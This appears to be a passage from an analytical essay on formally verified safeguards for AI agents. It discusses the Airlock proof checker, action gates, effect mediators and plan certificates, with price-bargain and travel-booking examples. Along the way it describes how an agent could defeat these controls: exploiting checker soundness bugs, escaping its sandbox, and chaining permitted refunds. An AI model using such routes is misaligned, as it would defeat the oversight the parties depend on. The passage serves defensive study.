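Sound checking is the assumption that the checker accepts proofs only of true statements. The agent could get a false statement accepted by exploiting a soundness bug, like those found in Lean in 2026. It has more chances than a seller who submits one proof, because it can try again after each rejection. Both parties can read the Airlock's log of accepted proofs and could later recheck them with a repaired checker, but by then the Airlock has already acted. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring several checkers to agree, which helps unless they all accept the same faulty proof.

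Coverage means that the tool models include every state the tools can produce. If the agency supplies the booking tool, it could omit a cancellation fee from the model, even though the tool later adds that fee to the total. The agent could then honestly prove that a booking stays within 2,000 euros, but the recorded total could still exceed that limit.

The assumption about initialization and control is that the control step starts the contract correctly and never breaks a clause. The control step's author must prove this before the contract starts, but could base the proof on a false tool model. If stopping the computing jobs takes 10 minutes instead of the 5 in the model, a shutdown that begins at 90 euros ends with a bill of 110 euros.

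Execution integrity means that the Airlock follows its loop and carries out exactly the action it checked. Someone who controls the machine could wait until the checker accepts a 500-euro payment and then change the amount to 5,000. The parties can use remote attestation to confirm which software is running. Ciliberto and colleagues conclude that anyone may host an Airlock, but that conclusion is too strong when the host is an opponent with physical access to the hardware.

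These four assumptions concern the Airlock and its records. The other three connect the records to the world and extend the guarantee to every agent.

Fidelity means that the records describe the world correctly. For payments, the Airlock records the most it might have to pay before it requests a single-use card with that limit from the payment provider. If it waited for receipts, the agent could authorise two payments of 1,500 euros before either appeared in the total. The payment provider could break this assumption by allowing a charge above the card's limit. A hotel working with the agency could confirm a room and then give it to somebody else. The Airlock can check that the hotel sent the confirmation, but not that the hotel will honour it.

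Adequacy means that the clauses and the goal express what the parties want. Whoever drafts the contract can exploit any gap between the two. The formal goal in the travel example requires only a visa and a booked hotel for each night, so an agent could book three hotels in three different cities and collect the fee. A hotel could also write its description to raise the rating a language model gives it. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using AI agents to look for such unwanted outcomes before the parties sign, but they haven't tested this.

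Isolation means that the agent can affect what the contract protects only through the Airlock. The agent could break isolation by escaping from its sandbox and paying a hotel directly. Information can also leave through the company that runs the agent's language model, which receives everything the agent sends to the model. The parties have to decide whether the company may see the family's private data.

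Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that the parties record who is responsible for each assumption, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails. They point out that a promise to pay for a failure doesn't replace evidence that the failure won't happen. Such a promise is even less useful to a buyer who would never notice the failure.

### The price-60 bargain in an Airlock

The seller can turn the price-60 commitment into a contract by placing the good, or the only key that can transfer it, in the Airlock. The main clause is:

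If the Airlock has released the good, the buyer has paid at least 60 for it.

The agent can send messages and use a tool called "sell", which collects a price and then releases the good. The order matters because the clause must hold at every moment. If the tool released the good first, the buyer would briefly have it without having paid anything, so the agent couldn't prove that any sale was safe.

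With the right order, the model of a sale at price p includes three states: no payment and no release, payment of p without release, and payment of p with release. All three satisfy the clause if p = 75, but if p = 30, the third violates it, so the obligation is false. The agent can still write "I accept 30" in a message, but neither the agent nor a clerk on the telephone can deliver the good.

The buyer doesn't need to know whether the agent is a language model, a short program or a person typing. But the buyer does have to read the contract, the tool models and the control step, and should look for four problems in particular:

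- The contract may end too soon. If it returns the good to the seller on Friday and the buyer can wait until Saturday, the seller may then accept 30.
- The parties may be able to cancel it. In the travel contract, the family wants the clauses to hold. Here, both sides would gain by cancelling the contract after the Airlock refuses a sale at 30, much as Schelling's seller could pay to have the buyer's bet cancelled.
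- The seller may have kept a copy of the key.
- The clause doesn't protect the buyer's money. A tool that collected 75 and then stopped would satisfy it, so the contract should also require a refund if the sale fails.

A private refund from the seller's own bank account would still be outside the contract.

If the contract avoids these problems, the buyer can rely on it without reading the agent's code, but only as far as the seven assumptions are likely to hold. At a price of 60, the buyer needs a probability of at least 3/7 that the commitment is real. If the assumptions are independent and equally likely to hold, each must be about 89 per cent likely. At a price of 90, each must be about 98 per cent likely. A single assumption that the seller controls could easily fall short of that.

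### Proving a program once or proving each action

The seller can prove one general theorem, that any sale at 60 or more satisfies the clause. For each sale, the agent then only has to insert the price. The seller could go further by placing a small gate between the agent and the "sell" tool and proving once that the gate blocks every price below 60.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system of this kind for agents that change orders, issue refunds or edit customer accounts. The system checks each action against a fixed policy written in Lean. Allowed actions come with a proved guarantee, and the agent doesn't have to prove anything. If an action fails the check, the agent can correct it using feedback from the system, or Lean can repair it and prove that the repair is acceptable.

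| What the proof covers | Who must find it | After a change to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The whole commitment program | The program's author, before the deal | The author needs a new proof |
| A fixed gate | The gate's author, before the deal | The old proof still applies |
| One action | The agent, during the deal | The contract still applies, and the new agent proves its own actions |

A proof of the whole program works best when the program is short and rarely changes, because the seller has nothing more to prove during the bargain. A language model needs either a gate or a proof for each action. For a single minimum price, a gate is simpler and gives the agent less opportunity to attack the checker. A proof for each action is worthwhile when a good general rule is hard to write. For example, a seller might promise never to make a set of deals that could lose more than 1,000 in total,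 whatever its suppliers charge. A simple limit on each deal would reject many safe combinations, but an agent could prove that the particular combination it wants is safe.

### Checking the effects instead

Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, argue against relying on a proof about the code. They consider device drivers, the programs that operate hardware such as disks, in a future where language models rewrite a driver for each machine. Every new version would need a new proof. If one of the proof's assumptions is false, the user gets no warning, and the driver may do something that nobody can undo.

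Their alternative lets the driver only propose commands. A fixed program called a mediator compares each proposal with the original request and carries it out only if it matches the specification. Suppose the operating system requests a write to disk blocks 100 to 107, and the driver proposes to start at block 200. Memory protection doesn't stop this, because the data comes from the right place and block 200 is a valid address. The mediator rejects the command before the disk changes, because the proposed starting block doesn't match the requested one. A mediator for the price-60 bargain would compare the price with 60 in the same way.

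The Airlock also acts at the last moment before an effect, so the objection to proving code in advance doesn't apply to it directly. Unlike a proof checker, a mediator has to decide for itself whether an action is allowed, so its rules must be easy to evaluate. But an honest agent never has to give up an action because it couldn't find a proof.

Hu and colleagues list six conditions for a mediator to work. It must be able to:

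- tell which operation a command belongs to;
- see all the information that the specification depends on;
- group the commands of one operation and put them in order;
- intercept every change the untrusted code can make;
- know in advance every kind of result a command can have;
- check directly whether saved data will survive a crash.

An individual disk write isn't enough to identify the operation, because the same write could be part of creating a folder or deleting one. A price gate would have a similar problem if it saw only encrypted messages and couldn't tell an acceptance from a greeting.

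Like the Airlock, the mediator depends on a correct specification and on intercepting every effect. Hu and colleagues don't claim that their design has a smaller trusted base than a proof would have. They wrote a position paper, with no implementation or measurements.

### Certifying a whole plan

Checking actions separately can miss their combined effect. Yanglet, Wang and Capponi (2026) therefore propose in *No Certificate, No Execution* that an agent submit a trace, a structured record of its intended steps, evidence and approvals. The system carries out the steps only if a separate program certifies the trace under the applicable policy.

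Suppose a policy allows any sale at 60 or more and refunds of up to 30 for damaged goods. An agent could sell for 60 and then refund 30 for damage that doesn't exist. Each action is permissible, but someone who checks the whole trace can see that the buyer ends up paying 30.

The Airlock can prevent it too, but only if the contract records refunds and its clause covers the price after refunds. The agent then can't prove that the refund is safe, because it would leave the buyer with the good for 30. If the clause covers only the original price, Theorem 1 still holds, but the refund goes through. Proofs of separate actions therefore give a useful guarantee only when the clause covers the actions' combined result.

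*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) illustrates how small faults can accumulate, though it tested a different kind of system, without certificates. For each of four AI agents, the evidence refuted at most 2 per cent of the claims, yet 37 to 41 per cent of the memos contained at least one refuted claim.

An agent can't easily write a complete plan for a negotiation because it doesn't know the other side's next offer. It would have to plan for every possible reply or obtain a new certificate after each one. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a more flexible arrangement for an agent that deletes old drafts and merges the remaining notes. Lean's proof kernel rejects any sequence that contains an action whose precondition doesn't hold, such as deleting a file outside the permitted area. The system then leaves out the forbidden step, logs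 it and carries out the rest.

### Missing measurements and harm to outsiders

Ciliberto and colleagues don't report how long agents take to find proofs, how often they complete their tasks or what the system costs. Slow proof search would be a serious weakness, because the Airlock rejects even a safe action if the agent can't find a proof before its request expires. The proofs for the price-60 bargain would be easy, but nobody has shown how agents would manage with a contract with many suppliers and hidden prices.

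The proposed test would count completed tasks, violations, rejected actions and expired requests, and compare the total cost with that of other safeguards. Counting completed tasks is essential, because an Airlock that rejected everything would never violate a contract. The current theory covers only one agent under one contract and leaves agents that share resources to a second paper.

Even a system that performed well on such a test could harm people who never signed the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that reliable commitments can support harmful coordination and make threats more convincing. For example, two competing sellers could each place their goods in an Airlock with a clause that forbids sales below 60. Each could check the other's contract before signing, as players in a program equilibrium read each other's programs. A buyer who could have paid 30 by making the sellers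 compete would then have to pay 60, and the proofs would help the sellers keep the price up. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts might need approval or public disclosure, but don't say who would decide which ones to allow.
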